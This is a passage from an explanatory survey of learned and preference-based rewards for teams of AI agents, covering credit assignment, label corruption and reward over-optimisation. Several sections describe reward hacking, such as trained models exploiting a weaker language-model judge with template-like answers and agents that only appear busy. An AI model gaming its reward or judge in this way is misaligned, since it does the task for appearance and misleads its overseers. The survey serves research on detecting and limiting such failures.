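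Old pairs still have some value for a reward model. The default method multiplies a pair's weight by 0.8 each round, so a pair from three rounds ago counts about half as much as a new one. The direct method worked best with a factor of 0.2, which gives almost no weight to pairs more than one round old. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs variety, while the direct method does better with a high proportion of good answers to imitate. They tuned both factors, which may explain some of the default method's lead.

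The comparator matters because it supplies half of the answers that the oracle judges. Stronger comparators lowered the summary score, even though their answers give the team something to aim for. When the researchers replaced the copy of the current team with models four times as large, the summary score fell from 86.3 to 66.5 and the code pass rate fell from 61.0% to 50.0%, while tool use barely changed. Replacing the copy with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model from another developer, raised the code pass rate slightly, to 63.5%, but reduced the summary score to 70.1.

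According to Liu and colleagues, small agents may be unable to produce the kind of answer that a stronger comparator wins with. If the comparator wins nearly every pair, the labels probably also contain little information about which of the team's own answers is better, yet the reward model has to rank those answers during training.

The worst comparator for separate agents was a central coordinator, whose answers could draw on information from both sides of the team, while each agent had to act on its own part. Training with the resulting learned reward lowered the code pass rate from 50.0% to 20.3%. A reward model can correctly learn that tightly coordinated answers are better and still be a poor guide for agents that can't see the information they would need to coordinate.

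### More agents, more computation

Adding a third agent gave mixed results. In tool use, it raised the untrained team's score from 12.8% to 17.5%, but after training on the learned reward, the three-agent team reached only 18.4%, compared with 22.7% for two agents. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to harder credit assignment and to the reward model having to learn from longer joint histories without additional labels. In travel planning, splitting meals and sightseeing between two agents raised the pass rate after training slightly, from 70.5% to 72.6%. Liu and colleagues don't report results for a three-agent team trained on the oracle reward, so it isn't clear whether the performance gap between the learned and oracle rewards grows with team size.

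Training with the learned reward also took more computation. The tool-use team needed four hours on two processors with the oracle reward, and ten hours on three processors of the same type with the learned reward. That is nearly four times the processor time for about a third of the improvement. The experiment didn't need human labels, so these figures leave out the cost of collecting them.

### A separate judge for every agent

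Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) report a better result for learned rewards in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. They argue that a judge struggles to compare the behaviour of a whole team whose members have different jobs. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent has its own judge, which compares two short segments of team behaviour and picks the one in which that agent did better.

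The system fits one reward model per agent and sums their outputs to get the team reward. An extra term in the fitting discourages the models from predicting a lower team total for a segment that one agent's judge preferred. At regular intervals, the system requests labels on another 300 segment pairs per agent, updates the reward models and recalculates the rewards of stored experience.

The policies learn through QMIX, the team algorithm that also served as a baseline in the apple-picking study. It estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines the estimates so that raising one never lowers the team's total. For comparison, the researchers trained QMIX on the reward supplied with each environment. They used three small simulated tasks with moving particles:

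- Three agents spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding.
- A stationary speaker sees which landmark is the target and directs a listener who can move but can't see the target.
- Two agents, each with only part of the information about the targets, try to reach both.

A fourth task simulates a phone factory with three stages: mounting components, assembly and testing. One agent controls each stage and chooses a low, medium or high speed. The written team reward adds 0.5 for each finished phone, and subtracts 1 for each item that overflows a stage's buffer and 0.02 for each unit of energy. A step with four finished phones, one overflow and ten units of energy earns 2 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The first stage can finish more work by running fast, but it may overflow the second stage's buffer.

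Over five runs per task, MAGPIE's learning curves ended close to those of QMIX with the written reward. In the landmark-covering task, MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly and finished slightly lower. Its results also stayed close to QMIX's when that task had six agents instead of three. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate final returns, so small losses are hard to measure.

MAGPIE's success complicates the lesson about critics, because QMIX also learns to estimate future reward, and in these tasks it did so successfully from a learned reward that kept changing. The states are far simpler than texts written by language models, and each reward model received hundreds of new labels at a time rather than four. Recalculating old rewards also prevents QMIX from training on outdated ones. When Mu and colleagues removed both the continued labelling and the recalculation, the agents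 learned much less well. Critics therefore seem to need a learned reward that is accurate enough and kept up to date, which Liu and colleagues' reward model may not have been.

The labels, however, came from scoring rules that the researchers wrote for each role. In the landmark task, the rule rewards short distances to the landmarks and penalises collisions, as the environment's reward does. In the factory, the rule for the first stage rewards that stage's throughput and the number of phones the whole line finishes, and penalises overflows at that stage and the next. Writing three such rules requires much of the reward design that learning is meant to avoid.

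These rules may also have given MAGPIE an advantage, because they provide information about each agent's performance, while QMIX with the written reward receives only one number for the whole team. This more detailed information could have offset any loss from learning the reward. Training QMIX directly on the scores from the role rules would separate the two effects, but Mu and colleagues didn't report such a test.

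MAGPIE did better than methods that learn from a single label for the team. But whenever the agents' own preferences conflicted, the researchers gave those methods a random label, to imitate an overloaded human judge. If three agents' preferences were independent coin tosses, they would conflict three times out of four. Real preferences within a team agree more often than that, but the team-label methods may still have received a lot of noise that MAGPIE avoided. The comparison shows that separate clean labels work better than a partly random team label, but it is weak evidence of how well people can judge a team.

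### When the training method changes too

The least favourable result comes from the same landmark-covering task. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave each of three agents its own small network that adds a learned reward to the written one. The network sees only what its agent observes and trains alongside the agent's policy, without any preference labels. The table compares this method with two others, averaged over three runs:

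| Method | Critic | Reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Shared, sees the whole state | Written, with bonuses | 1.92 |
| IPPO | One per agent | Written, with bonuses | −23.19 |
| Learned shaping | One per agent | Written, with bonuses, plus a learned term | −24.20 |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of adding the learned reward term. They differ by about one point, which is not statistically significant, though with only three runs a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Akella emphasises the 26-point gap between the first and last rows and concludes that coordination needs centralised training, but those rows differ in both the critic and the reward, so the gap can't be attributed to the learned reward.

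Even the large gap is hard to interpret. The environment's own reward only subtracts distances and collision penalties, so it can never rise above zero. MAPPO's 1.92 must therefore include the bonuses for covering landmarks and approaching them. Yet its agents covered only 0.27 landmarks on average, against 0.96 for IPPO and 0.89 for learned shaping. Akella thinks MAPPO's agents found clever positions that reduce the total distance, but a difference in how the methods were scored could also explain the pattern. Akella also writes that learned shaping improved coverage by 7.5% over IPPO, but the reported figures show a decrease of that size.

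The experiment also doesn't test whether a learned reward can replace the written one, because the learned term is added to the written reward. The networks weren't trained on human judgements, so they had no information about the goal beyond what was in the written reward. At most, they could have put that information in a form that made learning easier.

### What labels from an oracle can measure

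Liu and colleagues' experiment and MAGPIE both start with a score that somebody wrote, turn it into comparisons, and test how well it can be recovered from them. This measures how much performance a team loses by training on the recovered score instead of the original, but it doesn't show whether a learned reward captures a goal that nobody could write down.

In the summarising task, for example, the oracle reward never compares the summaries with the post, and a reward model that scores 86.3 has learned most of what that reward favours. If people had supplied the labels, they would presumably have preferred accurate summaries. The team might then have served readers better but scored well below 86.3, which would have been counted as worse performance under the same design.

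Scoring teams by the oracle, which is the written reward, favors the team that trained on it. If a team trained on a learned reward still scores higher, the likely reason is chance or a training signal that was easier to learn from, not that the learned reward captures the goal better.

In other ways the design favours the learned reward. Its labels come from an oracle, which never tires, contradicts itself or misreads an answer as human raters do. Liu and colleagues' reward model would have little protection against such errors, because it receives only four new pairs per round and one mistaken label would be a quarter of the new evidence. Human raters would also have to judge long joint histories in which each agent saw something different. The DeepMind study in Playhouse did use human labels and human evaluators, but it varied the range of training tasks along with the reward. None of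 the three team studies here asked people to judge the finished teams.

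## Can a learned reward tell which agent contributed what?

When a judge prefers one team run to another, the label doesn't show whose actions made that run better. Suppose one cook serves three soups in the first clip while her partner stands idle in the corridor, and in the second clip both cooks work steadily but serve only two soups between them. A judge who cares about how many soups are served prefers the first clip, and the label counts in favour of everything in it, including the idling.

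*Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a team of three in which one member performs worse in the preferred run than in the other. Kou and colleagues expect such cases in recorded data because, for example, a team's robots may have operators of differing skill.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only each clip's total reward, so it can't determine how much each cook contributed. Suppose a reward model credits the busy cook in one clip with 3 and the idle one with 0, and credits each cook in the other clip with 1. The totals are 3 and 2, so the model predicts that the judge prefers the first clip with a probability of 0.73. Crediting the idle cook with 3 and the busy one with 0 gives the same totals and fits the label equally well. More labels help only if they come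 from runs in which the two cooks' behaviour varies separately.

### What a written team reward leaves open

A written team reward doesn't assign credit either, since both cooks receive the same 20 points per soup. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe credit assignment as a fundamental challenge in training teams, especially when rewards are sparse. Value decomposition, a common approach, splits the team's estimated future reward into a part for each agent, but they note that it often leads to suboptimal policies when rewards are sparse. They instead have a language model generate rewards for each agent from a description of the task.

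With a written reward, however, the agents can learn about credit by trial and error. If soups are delivered at the same rate in episodes where one cook stands still, the returns show that her work made no difference. Every new episode supplies a correct reward, so estimates of credit can improve through experience alone.

A learned reward adds an earlier stage at which credit can be assigned wrongly. The reward model has to attribute each label to particular actions, and its mistakes become part of the reward. If it has learned to give an agent a point for each step spent standing in the corridor, another million episodes will keep rewarding that behavior unless new labels correct the model.

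### Dividing a team label

The least demanding remedy keeps one label per pair of runs and has the reward model divide the credit. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues do this in *Decoding Global Preferences* with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It predicts which of the team's runs is preferred from a weighted sum of rewards across agents and timesteps, so it can learn that one agent mattered more at a particular moment.

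But weights that help predict labels needn't match what each agent contributed. Kou and colleagues compared this model's predictions with the true rewards in one StarCraft scenario and found that it failed to recover them. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single scenario and from researchers proposing a rival method, but the result is what one would expect if many ways of dividing the credit fit the same labels.

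Good team labels may also be hard to obtain. Mu and colleagues give the example of a combat game, where a judge must weigh attackers, defenders and supporters at once and may become overloaded. One advantage of judging the whole team rather than each agent separately is that the judge can reward good teamwork without deciding who was responsible for it.

### Comparing agents with each other

*DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) learns from comparisons of which run was better, and adds comparisons of which agents contributed more within each run. A language model supplies the judgements and, according to Kou and colleagues, ranks the agents' actions at every timestep. Kang and colleagues report significantly better performance than their baselines in StarCraft tasks with sparse rewards.

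For two runs of T steps with N agents, this requires

2T × N(N − 1)/2

comparisons between agents. With 20 steps and five agents, that is 400. With ten agents, it is 1,800. Ranking five agents yields ten comparisons at once, so the annotator in the first case would produce 40 rankings, but that is still a lot of work for one pair of runs. Kou and colleagues add that the language model needs a detailed written description of each environment.

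Mu and colleagues object that such comparisons assume agents have similar roles. If one agent only sends signals and another only moves, their actions can't be measured on the same scale. Even in the kitchen, it makes little sense to ask whether adding the third onion is better than fetching a dish, because the soup needs both. A ranking also puts one cook first even when both perform badly.

Kou and colleagues avoid comparing unlike roles in their labels by comparing each agent with itself in the other run. This takes one label per agent in addition to the team label. Their method then works as follows:

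1. A predictor learns to reproduce both the team labels and the labels for individual agents.
2. The predictor labels new pairs of runs and gives each agent a weight, based on how well it seems to have done compared with its teammates.
3. Training makes each policy more like the good behaviour in both runs and less like the poor behaviour, without using a reward model.

An agent can therefore learn from good work even in a losing run. In some StarCraft scenarios, the method outperformed an algorithm that learned from recorded data with the true reward. But the weights in the second step again compare agents with their teammates, so the problem of unlike roles partly returns. The labels can also be unfair to an agent with a weak partner. A cook who waits at the counter because nobody has brought a dish will look worse than in a run with a quicker partner.

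### A separate judge for every agent

In MAGPIE, each agent's judge considers only how well that agent served the team, so no judge has to compare a speaker with a listener. MAGPIE performed nearly as well as the written reward in small simulated tasks.

Mu and colleagues support the approach with an idealised procedure. It goes through the agents one at a time and tries alternative policies for each while the teammates' policies stay fixed. If the agent's judge ranks the result higher, the agent adopts the new policy. The procedure stops when no judge ranks any further change higher. They prove that it ends in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's return by changing its own policy alone. Every accepted change raises the return and there are finitely many policies, so the procedure must stop.

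The proof assumes that a judge prefers a change to one agent's policy if and only if it raises the team's expected return, so the judge has to solve the credit assignment problem. In the phone factory, for instance, the first stage's judge has to know whether working faster will overwhelm the second stage. The simulated judge accounted for this because the researchers' scoring rule included overflows at the next stage.

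The judge also sees only particular segments, while the expected return averages over good and bad luck, so a worse policy will sometimes produce the better segment. The proof handles segment length by letting segments grow without limit, but a single long run can still be lucky. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is computationally impractical and present it as a conceptual framework.

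### Learning each agent's values directly

In *O-MAPL*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) skip the reward model and learn the value of each agent's actions from whole-team preferences. They argue that training a separate reward model requires a large set of preferences, and that a mismatch between the reward-learning and policy-learning stages can harm the policy.

The method uses a relationship between rewards and values. The value of a joint action, Q, is the future reward the team can expect after taking it, including the immediate reward. The value of a state, V, is what the team can expect from there. This gives

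reward = Q(state, joint action) − γ × expected V(next state).

If an action has a value of 12, the next state has a value of 10 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward is 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. O-MAPL adds up these implied rewards for each run, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the values until they fit the labels.

O-MAPL divides value among the agents by making the team's value a weighted sum of values that each depend on one agent's own observation and action, so each agent can act on its own part. Bui and colleagues chose a weighted sum because it makes the fitting problem convex, which helps stabilise training, and because a two-layer network tends to overfit when data are limited. O-MAPL outperformed existing methods on StarCraft and simulated robot tasks, with preferences supplied by rules and language models.

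The system in which Bui and colleagues turned final scores into preferences uses value decomposition to divide credit among the agents as it learns from those preferences. This produces reward signals for the whole team and for each agent, and the system trains the policies on both.

A weighted sum can't represent every kind of teamwork. Suppose two cooks each choose the left or right pot at the same time, and the team earns 1 if they choose the same pot and 0 otherwise. In any weighted sum, the values of left-left and right-right must have the same total as the values of left-right and right-left, but the true totals are 2 and 0. The closest fit gives every combination a value of 0.5, which gives the cooks no reason to coordinate. The problem is less serious if one cook can see the other's choice before acting, because the values of her actions can then depend on that choice.

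This table shows how many labels each approach needs for two runs of 20 steps with five agents:

| Approach | Labels | What determines an agent's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with team labels | 1 | Weights that help to predict the labels |
| DPM | 401 | Rankings of agents at every step |
| Same agent across two runs | 6 | One label per agent and one for the team |
| MAGPIE | 5 | A separate judge for each agent |
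| O-MAPL | 1 | A weighted sum of the agents' values |

The two approaches that use a single label rely on the model's structure to divide the credit, so that structure limits how well they can divide it. The other approaches get more evidence about individual agents, but someone has to know enough to provide it.

### What if only matching choices have labels?

The labels also have to cover the right behaviour. Suppose that, in the game with two pots, the recorded cooks always chose the same pot, and the judge preferred left-left to right-right 73% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, left-left is worth 1 more than right-right. The model can divide this difference between the cooks in many ways:

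| Joint choice | Any labels? | Equal credit | Unequal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Both right | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Cook 1 left, cook 2 right | No | 0.5 | 3 |
| Cook 1 right, cook 2 left | No | 0.5 | −2 |

In the third column, choosing left adds 0.5 for each cook. In the fourth, it adds 3 for cook 1 and subtracts 2 for cook 2. Both versions fit the labels perfectly, but agents trained on the fourth column will choose different pots to get a reward of 3 that the judges' labels don't support. A more flexible model could assign any numbers to the last two rows.

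The researchers need examples in which one cook changes pots and the other does not. No number of additional labels for matching choices would help.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) generalizes this. Data that cover only an equilibrium are not enough to find one, but it is enough to also cover every change one agent could make alone while the others keep to the equilibrium. The paper's example with two players and two actions is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, but the missing information is the same.

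The theorem covers general-sum linear Markov games, where each agent can have its own reward, and the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear functions of known features. Every pair of runs has a separate label for each agent. A cooperative team with one shared reward is a special case. The guarantee does not extend to the neural-network reward models used in most experiments.

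The condition greatly reduces the number of combinations that need labels. Five agents with six actions each have 6⁵ = 7,776 joint actions in a single state, but one joint action and all the changes a single agent could make to it total only 1 + 5 × 5 = 26. Before training, however, nobody knows which equilibrium to collect data around. Researchers can instead label runs of the current policies, ideally with one agent at a time doing something different. Coverage may therefore be one reason Liu and colleagues got better results from labels collected during training.

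### When some labels are false

Coverage also affects how much damage bad labels can do. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and change a fraction c of its entries in any way. They measure the damage by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

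Their methods begin by fitting each agent's reward with a robust version of the usual statistical procedure, designed to tolerate corrupted labels. They then estimate how much each agent could gain by deviating and look for a joint policy with a small gap. The guarantee depends on coverage:

- If the data cover every direction in which the features can vary, the part of the gap due to corruption grows almost in proportion to c.
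- If the data cover only an equilibrium and the changes one agent could make alone, it grows in proportion to √c.

Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would therefore cut this part of the bound to about a quarter in the first case but only to half in the second, because √0.04 is 0.2 and √0.01 is 0.1. The bounds also grow with the number of agents and the length of the runs. Some growth with the number of agents is expected, since the gap is the sum of all their possible gains.

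These results also apply to linear Markov games with a label for each agent. The bounds hold even against an attacker who may change anything, so they also cover a careless judge who blames the wrong cook in a small share of runs. But the two methods for finding Nash equilibria are computationally intractable, so Nika and colleagues offer a faster method for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents can coordinate through a shared random signal, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it.

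### How errors add up across a team

Mu and colleagues provide a bound for honest but imperfect reward models. Suppose the learned reward for each of n agents is wrong by at most ε_r per step, in every state and for every joint action. If the team reaches a Nash equilibrium under the sum of the learned rewards, no agent can gain more than

ε = 2nε_r / (1 − γ)

under the true sum by changing its policy alone.

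The errors of n models can add up to nε_r per step. Dividing by 1 − γ sums this over all future steps, which are equivalent to 100 undiscounted steps when γ = 0.99. The factor of 2 is needed because the learned reward can overrate the current policy and underrate the alternative by the same amount.

With three agents and a per-step error of 0.01, ε = 2 × 3 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 6. With ten agents, it is 20. If each agent's reward lies between 0 and 1, the maximum discounted return is 300 for three agents and 1,000 for ten, so the bound is 2% of the maximum in both cases. The bound becomes looser for larger teams if the total reward stays on the same scale and each model's error stays the same.

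A small ε doesn't guarantee a good result for the team. Suppose the two cooks earn 10 if both use the left pot, 2 if both use the right pot and 0 if they choose differently. When both use the right pot, either one would reduce the reward from 2 to 0 by switching alone. So this is an equilibrium with ε = 0, even though the team would gain 8 if both switched. Data on right-right and the two mismatched choices would meet Zhang and colleagues' condition for this equilibrium without including any examples of left-left.

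The same arithmetic gives a better guarantee if training finds the joint policy with the highest learned return. With three agents, that policy's true return is at most 6 below the best possible. But practical team algorithms can settle on an equilibrium like the right-hand pot instead.

The bound also depends on a uniform error, ε_r, that the paper doesn't fully establish. Mu and colleagues state that ε_r falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labels, so four times as many labels would halve it. But the finite-data result they cite limits the average squared error over labelled behaviour, not the largest error anywhere. A reward model can have a small average error on matching choices and still be badly wrong about mismatched ones.

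### Adding rewards learned at different scales

MAGPIE adds up reward models that were fitted to different judges. According to Mu and colleagues' theorem, even unlimited labels determine each agent's reward only up to a constant and a positive scale factor, but their proof of the bound uses the same constant and scale factor for every agent. Different constants do little harm when all episodes have the same length, because they add the same amount to every policy's total reward, but different scales can change which policy is best.

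Such differences can arise when some judges are more consistent than others. If two segments truly differ by 1 and one agent's judge picks the better one 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model learns a difference of 1. If another agent's judge picks the better one 95% of the time, the model learns a difference of about 3. The second agent's reward then has about three times the scale, even though its work is no more important. Mu and colleagues' simulated judges always prefer the segment with the higher score. With such labels, scaling up the rewards keeps improving the fit, so the final scale depends partly on the network and on how long it trains.

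Suppose cook 1's reward has three times the scale of cook 2's. The table shows two changes in which one cook takes a shorter route and makes the other wait:

| Change | True effect on cook 1 | True effect on cook 2 | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook 2 takes the shorter route | −1 | +2 | +1 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Cook 1 takes the shorter route | +1 | −2 | −1 | +3 − 2 = +1 |

Training on the learned total discourages the change that helps the team and encourages the one that hurts it. MAGPIE's theory assumes that when a judge prefers a change, the agent's gain outweighs the combined loss to its teammates. This assumption rules out the second row but not the first, where cook 2 gains 2 and cook 1 loses only 1, yet training on the learned total still discourages that change. The theory therefore also needs the learned rewards to share a common scale. Without one, the bound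 can fail even if each reward model perfectly reproduces its own judge's preferences.

MAGPIE's penalty for giving a preferred segment a lower team total offers some protection in practice, since it would apply to the first row. But the penalty's weight is only 0.02 relative to the main fitting objective, and Mu and colleagues do not prove that it makes the scales match.

Whole-team labels could help here. If a judge prefers the run with cook 2's shorter route, that is evidence that cook 2's gain outweighs her partner's loss. In the simpler versions of Kou and colleagues' predictor, the team's score is an average of the same individual scores that are fitted to the labels for each agent. The team labels therefore help determine how much one agent's gain counts against another's loss, which separate judges cannot determine from their own comparisons.

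## Does optimising a learned reward distort behaviour?

Agents can learn the wrong behaviour from a reward model that is accurate on almost all of its data. Training favours whatever behaviour the model scores highest, and the model sometimes gives that score in error.

### One rare mistake

Suppose two cooks can behave in three ways, and a reward model scores each of them:

| Behaviour | Share of the data | True worth | Learned score |
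|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the work | 50% | 8 | 8.1 |
| One cook idling | 49.9% | 5 | 4.9 |
| A show of busyness | 0.1% | 0 | 9 |

Both cooks can look busy by hurrying around with dishes but serving nothing. The reward model scores this behaviour 9 points too high, but the behaviour makes up only 0.1% of the data. The model's error on the rest is 0.1, so its average error is only about 0.11 (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.499 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 9). An algorithm that maximises the model's score will still choose this behaviour, and the team will earn 8 points less than it would by sharing the work.

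The labels might not cover this behaviour at all. If researchers draw 1,000 clips at random to make 500 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that none shows it. After training, the cooks do only this, and researchers call such a change distribution shift because the cooks' behaviour has moved away from the data the reward model learned from.

The damage depends on how hard the algorithm searches. One simple method, best-of-n sampling, draws n clips from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, this gives:

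| Clips to choose from | Average learned score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

With ten clips, the search nearly always finds cooks who share the work, but with 1,000 it usually finds cooks who only look busy. The learned score keeps rising after the true value starts to fall, so it can't be used to detect the decline. A badly written environment reward can fail in the same way.

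### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal definition that compares two rewards, such as a learned reward and the true one. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

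J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. For example, suppose that cleaning the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen of a house is worth 1 each to a robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, as long as the robot never chooses its rooms at random.

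Many more pairs of rewards count as hackable under this definition when policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Suppose a reward model scores sharing the work, idling and a show of busyness at 8, 2 and 0, while their true rewards are 8, 5 and 0. The model ranks the three behaviours correctly, but cooks who toss a coin to choose between sharing the work and a show of busyness average 4 under both rewards, which is better than idling under the learned reward and worse under the true one.

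Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable in this sense, but Skalse and colleagues point out that agents won't necessarily hack it. Their definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as a low learned score for excellent behaviour that training would never find.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the agents' behaviour before training. A reward counts as a proxy for the true reward if the two have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This condition separates plausible rewards from useless ones. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

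The kitchen example meets this definition if the data come from the reference policy. The learned and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.98, but the optimised cooks earn a true return of 0, compared with 6.5 for the reference policy. Even a very high correlation therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking.

### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a given correlation is worth:

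true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain / σ_learned − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are improvements over the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the reference policy's. It becomes very large when agents often do something that the reference policy rarely did.

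Treating each kitchen behaviour as a single action gives these results:

| New policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share the work | 1 | at least +1.25 | +1.5 |
| Always make a show of busyness | 999 | no worse than −6.6 | −6.5 |

The theorem guarantees an improvement if the cooks switch to sharing the work, but it doesn't rule out a disaster if they switch to just looking busy.

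The guarantee has conditions that are hard to meet in practice. Researchers need to know the correlation with the true reward, which they usually can't measure. The new policy must also do only things that the reference policy sometimes does. If the show of busyness made up 0% of the reference policy's behaviour instead of 0.1%, the theorem would no longer apply to it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the result for a single agent, not for a team whose members each see only part of the environment.

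### New agents trained on an old reward

Distribution shift can also hurt agents that never find a large error in the learned reward. In 2023, McKinney and colleagues froze learned rewards and used them to train new agents from scratch. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. They trained each reward model on 2,000 comparisons but varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

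More training raised the original agent's true return but lowered that of the new agents. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled original agent fills the data with examples of good running, so the reward model has little evidence about how to get from clumsy movement to good running, which an untrained agent needs to learn. The original agent could still do well because it had learned alongside the model, when its own clumsy attempts were being labelled.

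In another experiment, the agent moved around a small grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in one half. The original agents stayed mostly in the correct half, so the other half had few labels, and some reward models mistakenly gave very high scores to squares there. Some new agents trained on single reward models did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

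These experiments used single agents, simple tasks and synthetic labels that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. In a second, smaller grid world, training the original agent more didn't make the new agents noticeably worse. McKinney and colleagues therefore show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in complex tasks or teams.

### How the true score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Because human labels would have been expensive, the researchers used a large reward model instead of people as the oracle. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked the oracle's score, which rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores continued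 to rise.

The researchers describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's choices differ from the original's. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the oracle's score is

d(α − βd),

where α describes the early gain and β the growing damage. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and has vanished by the time d reaches 5. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The best-of-n formula came from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

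Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted the oracle's preferences little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from training, but they didn't over-optimise more.

Under simple assumptions, random errors alone wouldn't cause this fall in true quality. Suppose half the variation in learned scores reflects true quality and the other half is independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of learned score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the learned score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to behaviour outside the reward model's training data, where the relationship between the two scores no longer holds. For example, longer answers might be better within the data, but a reward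 model that extends this pattern too far will reward rambling.

Training directly on preferences doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't remove the over-optimisation.

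### How much can more labels support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%, even though it takes 500 times as many labels. Multiplying the labels by ten justifies an increase of about 2.3 in K. Allowing more divergence than the labels can support risks over-optimisation.

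The theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so a label on one answer gives no information about an answer that nobody compared. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, so experiments are needed to test the theory. In the experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters provided the preferences used to train much smaller reward models. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best oracle scores with clean labels, and 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M itself fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The experiments also only chose or reweighted existing answers, and didn't train a policy.

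### When a language model is the judge

Many developers now use a language model to judge answers against a list of criteria called a rubric. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the model judges an answer to meet. This method needs no new preference labels, but the score is still a prediction of quality that training can exploit.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using a weaker judge, and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge. On a separate medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

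Yang and colleagues point out that the stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias in its scores can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, but a bias that grows as the answers change could. They also found that the trained models gave more uniform, template-like answers, which supports the idea that the models were exploiting the weaker judge.

The rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured with small reward models also appears when a modern language model is the judge. All these experiments measure quality with another model, so they miss mistakes that people share with that model.

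### Mistakes that need several agents

When several agents act together, a combination of rare behaviours can be much rarer than any one of them. Suppose each of three cooks looks busy without achieving anything in 10% of clips, independently of the others. All three do so at once in only 0.1% of clips. The labelled clips can therefore cover each agent's habits well but almost never include the combination that fools the reward model.

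Partners also adapt to one another. Suppose a reward model mistakes passing an empty dish back and forth for good coordination:

| Behaviour | Learned score | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooks work | 8.1 | 8 |
| One works while the other tries to pass a dish | 4 | 4 |
| Both pass the dish back and forth | 9 | 0 |

If both cooks are working, neither gains by trying to pass the dish alone, so training may never expose the reward model's mistake. Once both are passing the dish, neither gains by stopping alone. Even if new labels reduced the score for passing from 9 to 5, a cook who stopped alone would lower the pair's score to 4. The pair could therefore keep passing, although they would score 8.1 if both worked. A single agent controlling both cooks could switch them to working at the same time.

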